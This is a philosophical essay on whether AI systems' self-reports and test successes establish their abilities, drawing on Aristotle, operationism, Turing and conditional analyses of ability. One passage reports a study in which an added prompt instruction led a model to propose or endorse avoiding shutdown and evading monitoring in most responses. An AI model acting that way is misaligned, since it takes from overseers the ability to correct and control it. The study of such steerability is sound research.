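# Self-reports, tests and the ascription of ability to AI systems

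## The two questions and the terms they need

An ability is something a person or system can do, such as serving a tennis ball or translating a letter. People who work on artificial intelligence usually call this a "capability". They learn what an AI system can do mostly by testing it, and sometimes by asking it. This raises two questions. Can a system's own statement that it can do something establish that it can? And must a system have succeeded at something before anyone can say it has the ability? Philosophers have long debated similar questions about people, and much of the vocabulary comes from those debates.

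### A claim that nobody has tested

A user asks a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, what it is good at. Its reply includes the sentence "I can multiply two 12-digit numbers without tools." Nobody has ever seen the model do this. The task is well defined, since long multiplication of two such numbers involves 144 single-digit products and the result has 23 or 24 digits. But it is hard to guess without a test whether the sentence is true. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a test of R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, on 40 pairs of numbers at each length, with six attempts per pair. R1 always found the product when the numbers had up to six digits and almost always failed when they had more than twelve. R1 dates from early 2025 and its limit is no guide to newer models, but the test shows that 12 digits can be close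 to the limit of what a model can do.

Four claims are easy to confuse: that a model has an ability, that an observer is justified in saying so, that the model has succeeded in a trial, and that the model's output includes a statement that it has the ability. A trial is one attempt at a task under stated conditions, scored as a success or a failure. A self-report is a system's own statement about what it can do.

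Any of these claims can be true while another is false. The model may have the ability even if no one has ever given it a pair of 12-digit numbers. It may get one product right because that product appeared in its training text, and fail on every other pair. An observer may have excellent reasons to believe the model has the ability and still be mistaken. If an engineer had connected a hidden calculator, fifty correct products in a row would persuade any sensible person that the model itself could multiply, even if it couldn't. And a model can produce the sentence "I can" whether or not it can multiply, because it can learn to write fluently about arithmetic without learning to do it.

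The example is artificial in that anyone with a calculator could settle the matter in a few minutes. For some other abilities, a trial takes weeks of computing or would cause the harm the tester wants to prevent. In those cases, it matters a good deal which of the four claims the evidence supports.

### Having an ability and being justified in ascribing it

"Is success necessary?" is therefore two questions. The first is about what an ability is, and asks whether a model that has never multiplied two 12-digit numbers could still be able to. The second is about evidence, and asks whether anyone could be justified in crediting the model with the ability before it had done so. A person can hold that a model may have an ability without ever having succeeded, but that nobody is justified in crediting it with the ability until it has. On this view untried abilities exist, perhaps many of them,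 but nobody is entitled to assert any particular one. Someone who thinks that having the ability does require a past success can still accept a reliable record of the trial as sufficient evidence for people who didn't watch it.

A single success shows ability in one sense but not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a person who rolls a six with a fair die. She was able to roll a six in the sense that she did it, but not in the sense that she controlled the outcome. Alfred Mele calls the first simple ability and the second intentional ability. People who ask whether a model can multiply nearly always want to know about something closer to intentional ability, and a single lucky or memorised answer is little evidence of it.

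The same distinction applies to self-reports. A statement is *some* evidence of an ability if it is more likely to appear when the ability is present than when it is absent. Suppose, with invented figures, that models produce "I can" in 95% of the cases in which they can do the task and in 80% of the cases in which they cannot. The ratio of these rates is about 1.19, so an observer who was 50% confident that a model could do the task should become roughly 54% confident after seeing the statement. That is some evidence, but far too little to establish the ability, if establishing means justifying belief without further support. A model that produces "I can" in every case gives no evidence, however sincere the statement looks.

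Real figures fall between these extremes. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model's predictions were too high on average, but most models' predictions distinguished the tasks they solved from those they failed better than chance. Such a prediction is some evidence of whether the model can do the task, but not enough to settle it.

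### General and specific ability, competence and performance

A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving then and there. When she is at home, miles from a court and without a racquet, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general one, since she has the training and has served many times.

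Language models can also lack something they need to exercise an ability, like a player without a racquet. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models on multiplication and allowed each at most ten tokens of output. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text. The limit did no harm because the largest products had seven digits. But some of the models write every digit as a separate token, so under the same limit they could not print a 23-digit product even if they could compute it. They would lack the specific ability to answer, and their failure would not show whether they had the general ability.

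Another distinction is between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what a person or system shows on a given occasion. A capable tennis player with a racquet in hand who serves into the net has the competence and the opportunity but performs badly. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question. They say the format of the prompt and the length of the text can lower a model's performance in the same way. They hold that passing one test does not establish a capacity and that failing one does not disprove it.

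The distinction between ability and performance can be misused. If we treat every failure as a lapse of performance, no result could count against an ability. The distinction is useful only if we can say what interfered in a particular case and how to check that it did.

### The parts of a test

A trial needs a success condition, the rule for deciding whether it succeeded. This needs stating even in arithmetic, because studies score answers differently. Bolton and colleagues count an answer as correct only if every digit is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on multiplication among other tasks, accepts any answer within 0.5% of the true value. For the product of two 12-digit numbers, the looser rule would pass an answer with the first few digits right and some twenty wrong. One of the small models that Bolton and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-2B,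 got 56.4% of about 17,000 products exactly right, and its wrong answers missed by only 1.1% on average. Whether it "can multiply" those numbers depends partly on whether the speaker wants an exact product or an estimate.

The background conditions are everything in a test other than the model and the task: the wording of the prompt, the tools available, the settings that govern how the model picks its next word, and the time and money allowed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, call this the operational context and include the hardware in it. A background condition can determine which ability is being tested. "Without tools" rules out a calculator, but it's unclear whether it also rules out writing down the partial products. R1 could write at length before it answered, while the models with a ten-token limit had to produce the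 result almost at once. Similarly, few people who can multiply 12-digit numbers on paper can do it in their heads.

Elicitation means looking for conditions under which a system shows the ability it has. A tester who sees the model fail might raise the output limit, ask for the working line by line, or put spaces between the digits. If the model succeeds after one of these changes, the natural interpretation is that it already had the ability and the earlier test missed it. That interpretation becomes less natural as the help increases. If the prompt contains all 144 single-digit products, for example, much of the multiplication has already been done for the model.

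Much of this help comes from software. A harness is the code around a model that feeds it the task, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, a combination that can act as well as write.

Evaluators often summarize many trials of such agents as a time horizon, which is the task length at which they estimate that a model succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model has roughly even odds on tasks similar to those in the test that take a skilled person two hours. The estimate already extends beyond the trials, because it covers similar tasks that nobody has run.

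### Three kinds of self-report

A bare claim, such as "I can multiply two 12-digit numbers", is not tied to an attempt or to a particular pair of numbers, so nobody can score it against a single result. A prediction comes before an attempt at a specific task, as when a model is given two numbers and puts its chance of multiplying them correctly at 70%. An assessment comes after an attempt and concerns the answer the model has given. Psychologists draw a similar distinction for people, and *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) borrows their term "feeling of knowing" for the estimate, made in advance, of whether one will be able to give the right answer.

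A single system's bare claims, predictions and assessments can differ in quality. An assessment can draw on more evidence, because the model can check its own working. A student who could not have said beforehand whether she would solve an equation can often tell afterwards by putting the solution back in. Bare claims and predictions bear more directly on whether a system's word can replace a trial, because they have to substitute for a success that has not happened, whereas an accurate assessment reports one that has.

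In practice, it can be hard to separate a prediction from an attempt. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models to answer yes or no to whether they could answer particular test items. On mathematics, models trained to reason often worked through the problem before replying. If our model wrote out the whole multiplication before answering "yes, I can," its reply would be worded as a prediction but would be an assessment of work it had already done. Barkan and colleagues had the same problem and removed it by switching off written reasoning on single-step tasks.

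Moran and Whiting also used a less common question. After a model had answered correctly with the help of extra information, they asked it whether it could have done so without that information. The model's reply concerns an attempt that never took place, so the correct answer it gave with help does not confirm the reply. Models can also report partway through a long task. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor their own thinking, includes judgements made during a task. In a progress report of this sort, the model assesses the work already done and predicts how the rest will go.

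### What counts as the system

An ability has to belong to someone or something. The claim about multiplying 12-digit numbers could concern the bare model, meaning the trained network by itself, the model together with its tools, or a person who uses the model. The task is trivial with a calculator, and Bolton and colleagues note that commercial products often hand large calculations to a tool. A schoolchild with such a product can get the 24-digit answer in seconds, but it would be odd to conclude that either the child or the network can multiply 12-digit numbers unaided.

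Which of these owners is the right one depends on the purpose. A shop that wants correct invoices cares about the product with its tools, and a researcher who studies how networks represent numbers cares about the bare model. The mistake is to treat a finding about one as a finding about the other. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to specify what they are evaluating, including its version, its architecture where known, and whether it is an original model or one that somebody has trained further. Van Duijn and colleagues add that an ability missing from the bare model may appear in the larger system. They cite the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably once the software around them added explicit steps of reasoning and checking.

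Self-reports have the same problem, because it is often unclear what "I" refers to. "I can multiply two 12-digit numbers" may be true of the application on the user's screen, which includes a calculator, but false of the network that generated the sentence. A tester who disconnects the calculator and scores the claim as false has tested a different system from the one the claim described.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "ability" only for agents and their actions, and "power" for a wider class that includes the fragility of a glass. Applying "ability" to a language model therefore assumes either that the model is an agent or that the word has a broader use. People who test AI systems take the broader use for granted, but the questions about success and self-report arise either way.

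### The positions

The strictest view of ability holds that a person or system has an ability, or may be credited with one, only after demonstrating it. The conditional analysis holds that someone can do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. A version for machines replaces trying with a test of whether the model's output is best explained as directed at the task. Dispositional views treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, like a glass's disposition to break when struck. Romy Jaster defends the success view, which holds that to have an ability is to succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which one intends to act. The modal analysis, the most general of these views, holds that being able to do something means that doing it is possible in some restricted sense.

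People disagree about what evidence is needed to ascribe an ability to an AI system. Some give the system's self-reports some credit by default, as people do with each other, and withdraw it when there is reason for doubt. Others, more cautious, give self-reports credit only where a record of past reports and results supports them. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) holds that a model's statements about its own behaviour mostly reflect a general theory of AI assistants, with a favourable bias, and show no privileged knowledge of itself. A third group sets self-reports aside and infers an untried ability from success on related tasks. The most demanding accept only success at the task in question.

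## The view that an ability must be demonstrated

An extreme version of this view goes back to the fourth century BC. In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle attributes it to the Megarians, a circle of philosophers around Socrates' companion Euclid of Megara and Euclid's successors. They held that a thing can act only while it is acting, so that someone who is not building a house is unable to build one.

### Aristotle's replies to the Megarians

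Aristotle first objects that, on the Megarian view, a man stops being a builder whenever he puts down his tools, since being a builder means being able to build. But people acquire a skill by learning it, and they lose it by forgetting, through an accident or with the passage of time. A builder who stops for lunch has not forgotten anything, and he resumes building afterwards without relearning how. The Megarians would have to say that he lost the skill and got it back, and they cannot explain how either happened. Aristotle makes the same point about the senses. If people have sight only while they are seeing, they go blind many times a day.

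Aristotle also argues from change. A woman who is sitting is not standing, so on the Megarian view she is unable to stand. It is then false that she will ever get up, and whoever sits must sit forever. Chame (2022), in *On the Megarians of Metaphysics IX 3*, points out that this argument relies on a Greek word, *adynaton*, that means both "incapable" and "impossible". A Megarian could reply that the woman lacks the capacity now, but that it is still possible for her to stand later. The Megarian must then explain where the capacity comes from when she rises, which is the same problem as in the builder example.

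It is unclear whether anybody believed the thesis as a theory of ability. Chame notes that the evidence about the Megarians is thin, and thinks the thesis was a debating argument against Aristotle's distinction between having a capacity and exercising it. Its likely source is Eubulides of Miletus, who was famous for paradoxes such as the Liar, or one of his associates.

The thesis has equally odd results for AI systems. A language model computes only while processing a request. On the Megarian view, it would lose every ability between requests, even though its parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

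Aristotle's builder has built before, so the example is compatible with a milder thesis, that an ability requires at least one past success. The argument from change also applies to this thesis. Everyone who does something does it for a first time, and the milder thesis implies that they were unable to do it when they did. If the ability arrived only with the first success, it would be hard to say what an apprentice gains from years of training before she builds her first house alone. Such a late arrival is even less plausible for a language model, whose parameters normally do not change during a test. A model may get one multiplication right by luck, but if it gets its first fifty right, whatever enabled it to do so was there before the first.

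### Operationism

A similar idea returned in the twentieth century as a thesis about meaning. Percy Bridgman, a physicist at Harvard, created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke down. He had to devise new measures, which made him think hard about concepts that nobody has a way to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his 1927 conclusion that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The operations are mainly measuring procedures, and the thesis became known as operationism or operationalism.

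Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler, but they find the distance to the Moon by timing a round trip of light. Bridgman held that these are, strictly, two concepts of length. He thought scientists could use one word for both as long as the two procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used.

Psychologists took up the idea with enthusiasm. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, measured their hunger by the time since they were last fed. Someone who treated ability in the same way would say that "able to multiply" means getting right answers in a specified multiplication test. Unlike the Megarians, this person can say that a model keeps the ability between tests, but not that the ability is anything more than what the test measures.

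By the middle of the century most philosophers had turned against operationism, and their reasons apply to ability as well. Donald Gillies objects that if a procedure defines a concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the procedure is a good measure of it. A school that defined arithmetical ability as the score on its own exam could never discover that the exam was bad. Carl Hempel feared that defining a separate concept for each procedure would multiply concepts endlessly and defeat the search for a simple and unified account of nature. Bridgman himself admitted in 1938 that his formula went too far when people took it out of context. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote, in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, that the formula "cannot be taken literally".

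Uljana Feest offers a more modest reading of operational definitions. She argues that psychologists who proposed them were giving a partial and provisional account of which observations they would count as signs of the thing they studied. Tolman, for example, used hours without food to define hunger because he could control this in an experiment, but he did not deny that hunger is a feeling.

### Capability under a stated protocol

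Some people who evaluate AI systems use a similar rule. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines capability as "what the AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol". A protocol specifies the task, the background conditions and the scoring. Hoscilowicz prefers "capability" to "intelligence" because researchers disagree about what intelligence is but can observe and measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

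The definition still contains the word "can". If "can" means that the system succeeded when someone ran the protocol, a capability is just a record of past results. If it means that the system would succeed on another run, the definition already covers runs that have not taken place. Evaluators need the second meaning, since a score is of little use unless they can expect similar results from the next run.

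There is a good practical case for the rule. Claims that a system has an ability it has not yet shown are easy to make and hard to refute. Suppose a company claims that its model can multiply two 12-digit numbers, and the model fails in fifty trials. The company can always reply that a better prompt would have worked. If it had instead claimed that the model gets at least 45 out of 50 such products exactly right, without tools and with a given prompt and output limit, another laboratory could repeat the test and prove the company wrong.

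The rule also gives some protection against hype, but a public demonstration is not enough unless people keep to what the protocol covered. In 2014 Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading organised a contest at the Royal Society in London in which judges had to tell programs from people by conversation. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, calls the publicity that followed "preposterous", because the results were not significantly different from those of the Loebner Prize, a similar contest held every year since 1991. A report limited to the protocol would have covered only how often a particular program fooled particular judges in conversations of a particular length, and would have received little press coverage.

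The rule works best when the test and the job are nearly the same. Hernández-Orallo argues that evaluators should judge a specialised system by how well it does its task, but a general system by what it can do, or learn to do, on problems it has never faced. A demanding navigation test may be enough for software that steers a rover on Mars. But people value a general-purpose system partly for tasks that nobody listed in advance, and a test protocol cannot include those.

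### Changing protocols and missing tests

If a capability is whatever a protocol measures, it changes when the protocol does. Hernández-Orallo gives a formula for a system's average performance that makes this easy to see:

Φ = Σ p(μ) · E[R(μ)]

Here R(μ) is the system's score on task μ, E[R(μ)] is its expected average score over repeated attempts, and p(μ) is the weight of that task in the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 90% of short products right and 10% of long ones. If 80% of the items are short, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If only 20% are short, the same model scores 0.26. Someone who identifies the ability with the score must say either that the ability fell by almost two thirds when the tester changed the mix of items, or that the two tests measure different abilities with the same name. Bridgman would presumably have said the latter. But evaluators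 change prompts, tools and scoring rules all the time, and if each change defines a new ability, the result is the endless multiplication of concepts that Hempel worried about.

A defender of the rule could recommend reporting every score with its protocol. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the scores differ. In this example, they differ because the model is good at short products and bad at long ones, which is true under both protocols.

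Hoscilowicz's own experiment is hard to describe without something of this kind. Hoscilowicz added a short instruction to the end of each prompt in 76 test scenarios and measured the share of responses that proposed or endorsed behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or evading monitoring. For one model, Qwen3-30B Instruct, the share was 81.69% when the instruction gave priority to completing the objective without interruption, and 2.82% when it required openness and compliance with human overrides. Hoscilowicz interprets the gap as a measure of how easily people can steer the model, and does not suggest that the instruction changed whether the model was able to plan such behaviour.

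The same paper distinguishes between training a model to refuse dangerous requests and removing its "latent ability" to represent the hazard. But if a model refuses every request under the stated protocol, then by the paper's definition it has no capability under that protocol to remove. Hoscilowicz could answer that the model has the capability under another protocol, in which an attacker bypasses the refusals. This is reasonable, but it means that no single protocol can show that a model lacks a capability.

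Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that when people treat success on a benchmark as the capability itself, developers build systems to do well on the benchmark, and its assumptions gradually change what the field means by words like "reasoning" or "learning". Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it, assumes that the capability being measured stays the same, but Kalaitzidis argues that the field's definition of it changes too. The paper's main evidence is a detailed audit of one proposal for machines that learn autonomously, so it explains how this could happen better than it shows how often it does. But the danger follows from Gillies's objection, because a researcher who defines reasoning as a benchmark score cannot ask whether a system got the score without reasoning.

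The rule cannot be applied where there is no test, as with abilities that would take too long to test or be too dangerous to try. Bridgman wrote that if a question has meaning, there must be operations that could answer it. Taken strictly, this makes it meaningless to ask whether a model could do something that nobody knows how to test, though people seem to understand such questions. Bridgman was less strict about physics. He accepted talk of the stress inside a solid body, which is only indirectly connected to measurement, because the theory as a whole is connected to measurements at some point. Tests of related tasks might similarly provide indirect support for a claim about an untested ability.

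### Turing's concession

The best-known proposal to judge machines by a demonstration is weaker than people often assume. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing's reason for replacing the original question seems very similar to Bridgman's view.

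Turing conceded that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, but this would hardly show that he could not think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that the interrogator recognises the machine at once. Turing considered this a very strong objection, and replied only that nobody need worry about it if some machine does play the game well. He therefore offered success in the game as sufficient for the purpose, but did not claim that it was necessary.

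The concession makes sense only if thinking is something other than success in the game. Otherwise, a machine that thinks and loses would be a contradiction, and Turing would have had no objection to answer. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine with perfect arithmetic might have to make mistakes like this to pass for a human, so its performance could understate its ability.

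In Turing's imitation game, witnesses may brag about their strength or heroism as much as they like, because the interrogator cannot demand a practical demonstration. The interrogator can, however, test intellectual abilities through typed messages. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness claims to play chess, and the interrogator immediately sets a chess problem.

Whether success in the game is sufficient for thinking is a separate dispute. Hernández-Orallo argues that Turing introduced the game as a philosophical device for answering objections to machine intelligence, and that people have mistaken it for an actual test ever since.

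### A rule about the burden of proof

Turing's reasoning applies to more ordinary abilities too. Correctly answering fifty multiplication problems under known conditions is excellent evidence that a model can multiply, but the lack of a test doesn't show that it can't. The demand for a demonstration is therefore defensible as a rule about the burden of proof. Someone who claims that a system can do something should provide evidence, and other people are entitled to withhold belief until then.

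In this form the rule keeps most of its practical advantages. The company with the multiplying model still has to state its protocol and let others repeat the test. If it refuses, an evaluator can write that nobody has shown that the model can multiply such numbers. Writing that the model cannot multiply them is a further claim, which also needs evidence. Requiring evidence for negative claims matters most when the ability is dangerous. If only positive claims needed support, a model would count as harmless until someone tested it, and a developer could preserve that status by never testing it.

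A rule about the burden of proof does not explain what a builder still has when he is not building. Aristotle suggested that a thing is capable of something if nothing impossible would follow from its doing it. This allows for abilities that nobody has ever exercised, but it is very broad. Nothing impossible would follow from a beginner returning a champion's serve, yet most people would still say that she can't.

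## The view that an ability is what would happen if the agent tried

The conditional analysis of ability gives a simple reason why the beginner can't return the champion's serve: she would miss if she tried. Its usual form is:

S can A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

Here S is an agent and A is an action. The formula implies that anyone who would succeed on trying has the ability, and that anyone who has the ability would succeed on trying. Both claims have well-known counterexamples.

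### From choosing to trying

David Hume gave an early version of this view in 1748. He defined liberty as a power to act or not to act as the will determines, and thought everyone has it except a prisoner in chains. G. E. Moore took up the idea in 1912. Both were interested in free will. If "she could have stayed" means only that she would have stayed had she chosen to, it can be true even though earlier causes made it certain that she would leave.

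Moore's version used the verb "choose". Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, explains why later philosophers replaced it. People do some things without first choosing to, and a deliberate choice can spoil a highly skilled performance. By the 1960s many had settled on "try", which assumes less about what goes on in the mind before an action. Kittle quotes Brian O'Shaughnessy's definition of trying as intentionally doing whatever one believes one must do to succeed, assuming the rest of the world cooperates. When a man pushes a stuck door to open it, for example, his push is the trying.

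On this analysis, an agent can have an ability she never tries to use, because what matters is what would happen if she tried. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, give the example of Susie, a small child who speaks English. She can say "The world is everything that is the case", a philosopher's sentence she has probably never said, because she would say it if she tried. But Susie can barely hit a dartboard. Her next dart might hit the bullseye, yet few people would agree that she can hit it, and "if she tried, she would hit it" seems equally doubtful. The conditional analysis correctly distinguishes the two cases, whereas Aristotle's suggestion treats them alike because neither is impossible for her.

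Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, supports the analysis with judgements about probability. Ginger makes 10% of her free throws in basketball, and there is a 20% chance that her coach will send her on to take one. The chance that she will make a free throw is therefore 2%. But if someone asks how likely it is that she *can* make one, the natural answer is 10%, which is her chance of success given that she tries:

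Pr(S can A) = Pr(S does A | S tries to A)

If the coach leaves her on the bench, the chance that she made a free throw is zero, but the chance that she was able to make one still seems to be 10%. Mandelkern relies on his own intuitions, some informal polling and a few speakers of Hindi and French, so the evidence is modest. He also treats the equation as a default with exceptions. Still, the evidence suggests that people understand claims about the ability to do something nobody attempted, and can say how likely such claims are to be true.

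### The missed putt

J. L. Austin's objection concerns a good golfer who misses an easy putt. On Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, "she would hole it if she tried" is true if and only if she holes it in the situation where she tries that is most like the actual one. Since she did try, that situation is the actual one, and the conditional is false. But a good golfer does not lose the ability to hole easy putts by missing one.

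Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* retells this story with a gust of wind that carries the ball off course. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the golfer just misses. The second version is harder for the conditional analysis, because nothing outside the golfer accounts for the miss.

One reply, from the 1960s, is that the analysis concerns only specific ability. On this view, the golfer lacked the specific ability to hole that putt but kept the general ability to hole putts like it. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, point out that defenders of this reply must say that if you try to pick up a coin and it slips through your fingers, you were unable to pick it up on that occasion.

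A serious problem with this reply is that it implies nobody ever fails at something she was specifically able to do. Whenever someone tries, she has the specific ability if and only if she succeeds, which is the Megarian view restricted to occasions on which people try. The reply also departs from the usual meaning of specific ability, which is that nothing stands in the agent's way. A sudden gust stands in the golfer's way, so the reply is plausible for the first version of the story. On a calm day nothing does, and it is more natural to say that she was able to hole the putt and didn't. Even if the reply works, it leaves general ability without an analysis, and general ability is usually what people want to know about when they ask whether somebody can putt.

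### The red sweets

In Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample, by contrast, the conditional is true but the agent lacks the ability. Someone offers a man, whom Kittle calls Larry, a bowl of red sweets. Larry is unable to take one because he has a pathological horror of them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and cannot bring himself to reach for one. But he would take one if he tried, since his arm works, the bowl is close, and if he were trying, the phobia would no longer be stopping him.

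The same problem arises without a phobia. Vetter and Jaster discuss Betty, who is in a coma and cannot raise her arm. She would raise it if she tried, because she could try only if she were out of the coma.

Donald Davidson proposed replacing trying with desires and beliefs. On his version, a person can do something intentionally if she would do it given desires and beliefs that make it reasonable. This doesn't help, since the phobia also prevents Larry from having the desire. Another response distinguishes psychological from non-psychological ability and says that Larry has the second. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the ordinary notion of ability, which the analysis was meant to explain, seems to include both.

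Kittle thinks the example shows that the analysis is circular. If the analysis were about choosing, a defender could add that Larry must also be able to choose a sweet, and explain the ability to choose in some other way. The analysis would then be less general but still defensible. A defender can't give the same answer about trying, because trying to take a sweet is already acting, for instance by reaching into the bowl. Asking whether Larry can try is therefore asking whether he can do something, which is the question the analysis was supposed to answer.

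This is a serious objection to the conditional as a definition of ability, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what a trial shows. That person can accept "Larry is able to try" as a separate requirement and check it as well as possible, without settling the definition.

### Masks, finks and dispositions

Philosophers have found the same problem with objects. A disposition is a property such as fragility, which a glass has even if it never breaks. Masks and finks are counterexamples to the view that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. A mask stops the glass from breaking but leaves it fragile, as when someone stuffs the glass with styrofoam. A fink changes the disposition itself. Imagine a fragile glass that would turn into steel whenever someone was about to strike it. It is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. Finks can also work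 in reverse. Suppose a dead wire has a device that turns on the current when someone touches it. The wire is not now disposed to conduct electricity, but it would conduct if touched.

Vetter notes that these cases closely match the objections to the conditional analysis. The golfer in the gust is like the packed glass, since she has the ability but something external blocks the result. Larry is like the dead wire, since he lacks the ability but would have it in any situation where he tried.

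A group known as the new dispositionalists concluded that the problem was with simple conditionals and that abilities might still be dispositions. Michael Fara proposed in 2008 that someone has the ability to A in certain circumstances if and only if she has the disposition to A when she tries to A in those circumstances. This account handles masks well. A gymnast on a rocking boat would fall over if she tried to do a handstand, but she keeps the disposition she had on land, just as the glass stays fragile in its packing.

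Larry and Betty are harder for Fara because both seem to have the relevant disposition. He replies that nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions it cannot be in. If someone nails a rubber ball to a wall so that nobody can drop it, the ball no longer has a disposition to bounce when dropped. Similarly, Betty cannot try to raise her arm, so she has no disposition to raise it when she tries. Randolph Clarke finds this principle implausible. A ball's bounciness seems to depend on what it is made of, not on whether it is nailed to a wall, and salt stays soluble when sealed in an unbreakable container.

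Clarke also has a more general objection. Suppose something would prevent me from acting if I tried, and I have no say over whether it is there or whether it would stop me. I may still have the competence to act, but it is not up to me whether I use it, and in an ordinary sense I am unable to act. A dispositionalist can answer that the theory covers only general ability. That may be right, but defenders of the original analysis answered the missed putt by saying that theirs covered only *specific* ability, so neither theory accounts for both kinds.

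On Kadri Vihvelin's more complicated dispositional theory, an ability can be a bundle of dispositions, including dispositions to reason and to form intentions. A person in a coma might have only some of them. Vetter and Jaster reply with a variation on Betty's case in which the coma leaves all the mechanisms of her mind intact but prevents any thought from starting. She would keep every disposition involved in adding 279 and 315 in her head, but there is a good sense in which she could not add them. They conclude that an agent with an ability must be able to start the action herself, whereas a glass can be fragile without being able to start anything.

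They also doubt that abilities need to be as regular as dispositions. Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but he nearly always fails when he tries, so it would be odd to say he is disposed to do it.

### Doing one thing by trying another

Sometimes an agent can do something but would fail if they tried. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tries to, he will attend to his breathing and it will stop being normal. In another of Mandelkern's examples, someone has crossed the wires in a lift, so that button 2 leads to the third floor and button 3 to the second. A passenger who tries to reach the second floor will end up on the third. She can still reach the second floor, because she would get there if she tried to go to the third.

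Mandelkern and colleagues revised the formula to allow for this. On their act conditional analysis, S can A if and only if there is some practically available action B such that S would A if S tried to B. David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried, say, to play the piano for a few minutes. An action typically counts as practically available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of reaching the goal, and this depends partly on what she knows.

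The availability requirement is also meant to deal with Larry's case. If his phobia is so severe that nobody can seriously consider his trying to take a sweet, taking one is not an available action. "He can take one" is then false, even though "he would take one if he tried" is true.

The revised analysis explains why some questions about ability have two good answers. Suppose that one of ten buttons turns on an aircraft's autopilot and Jim doesn't know which. If his only relevant option is to press some button or other, the chance that he can turn on the autopilot is 1 in 10. If each button counts as a separate option, the chance is 1, because one of them is certain to work. But the options could also be five pairs of buttons. The chance should then be 1 in 2, because trying to press a button from the right pair would work half the time, yet nobody seems to understand the question that way.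 Mandelkern accepts that this is a challenge. He thinks a restriction on how people group actions would meet it, but he has not yet worked one out in detail.

Kittle argues that the revision does not solve Lehrer's problem, because people can have phobias without knowing it. If Larry is unaware of his, he can deliberate about the sweets and reasonably decide to take one, yet still be unable to try. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, independently describe a similar case, in which a well-meaning therapist has misled a patient into believing that she has no phobia.

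Defenders can answer that what is available depends on all the facts, including those the agent doesn't know. The phobia is one of these facts, so the sweets are not available. Kittle anticipates this kind of reply and poses a dilemma. If the added condition fails to capture what it is to be able to try, examples like Larry's will keep appearing. If it does capture this, the condition is already an account of ability, because trying is acting, and the conditional is unnecessary.

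The first half of the dilemma is convincing, but the second seems too strong. Suppose that Larry has no phobia and can reach for a sweet. Whether he can take one still depends on what would happen when he reached, and he would fail if the bowl had a glass lid. The conditional connects what an agent can do directly with what she can bring about by doing it. Kearl and Wallace think such analyses take for granted the ability to perform basic actions, such as raising an arm, which people do without doing anything else first. The analysis may therefore explain complicated abilities in terms of simple ones, but it does not explain the simple ones.

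Kearl and Wallace find the same gap in a theory from David Lewis's posthumously published notes. Lewis held that someone is able to do a thing if some basic action of hers would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action. He defined an obstacle as something that would prevent the action even if things were slightly different. Larry's phobia is an obstacle because it would still stop him if the bowl were a little closer.

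Kittle's other objections concern the scope of the analysis. Mandelkern and colleagues extend it to general ability by asking what would happen in enough normal situations. Kittle describes two people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, Mary only while listening to heavy metal and Marty only while listening to classical music. No single set of normal conditions suits both. At a heavy metal concert, it would be true to say that Mary can do it and false to say that Marty can. People also sometimes ask about plainly abnormal conditions, as when a lieutenant asks whether a bridge will hold soldiers marching in step. Kittle concludes that the relevant conditions are the ones the speaker has in mind. If so, saying that someone "can" do something often leaves the conditions unstated, and anyone testing the claim must first ask which ones the speaker meant.

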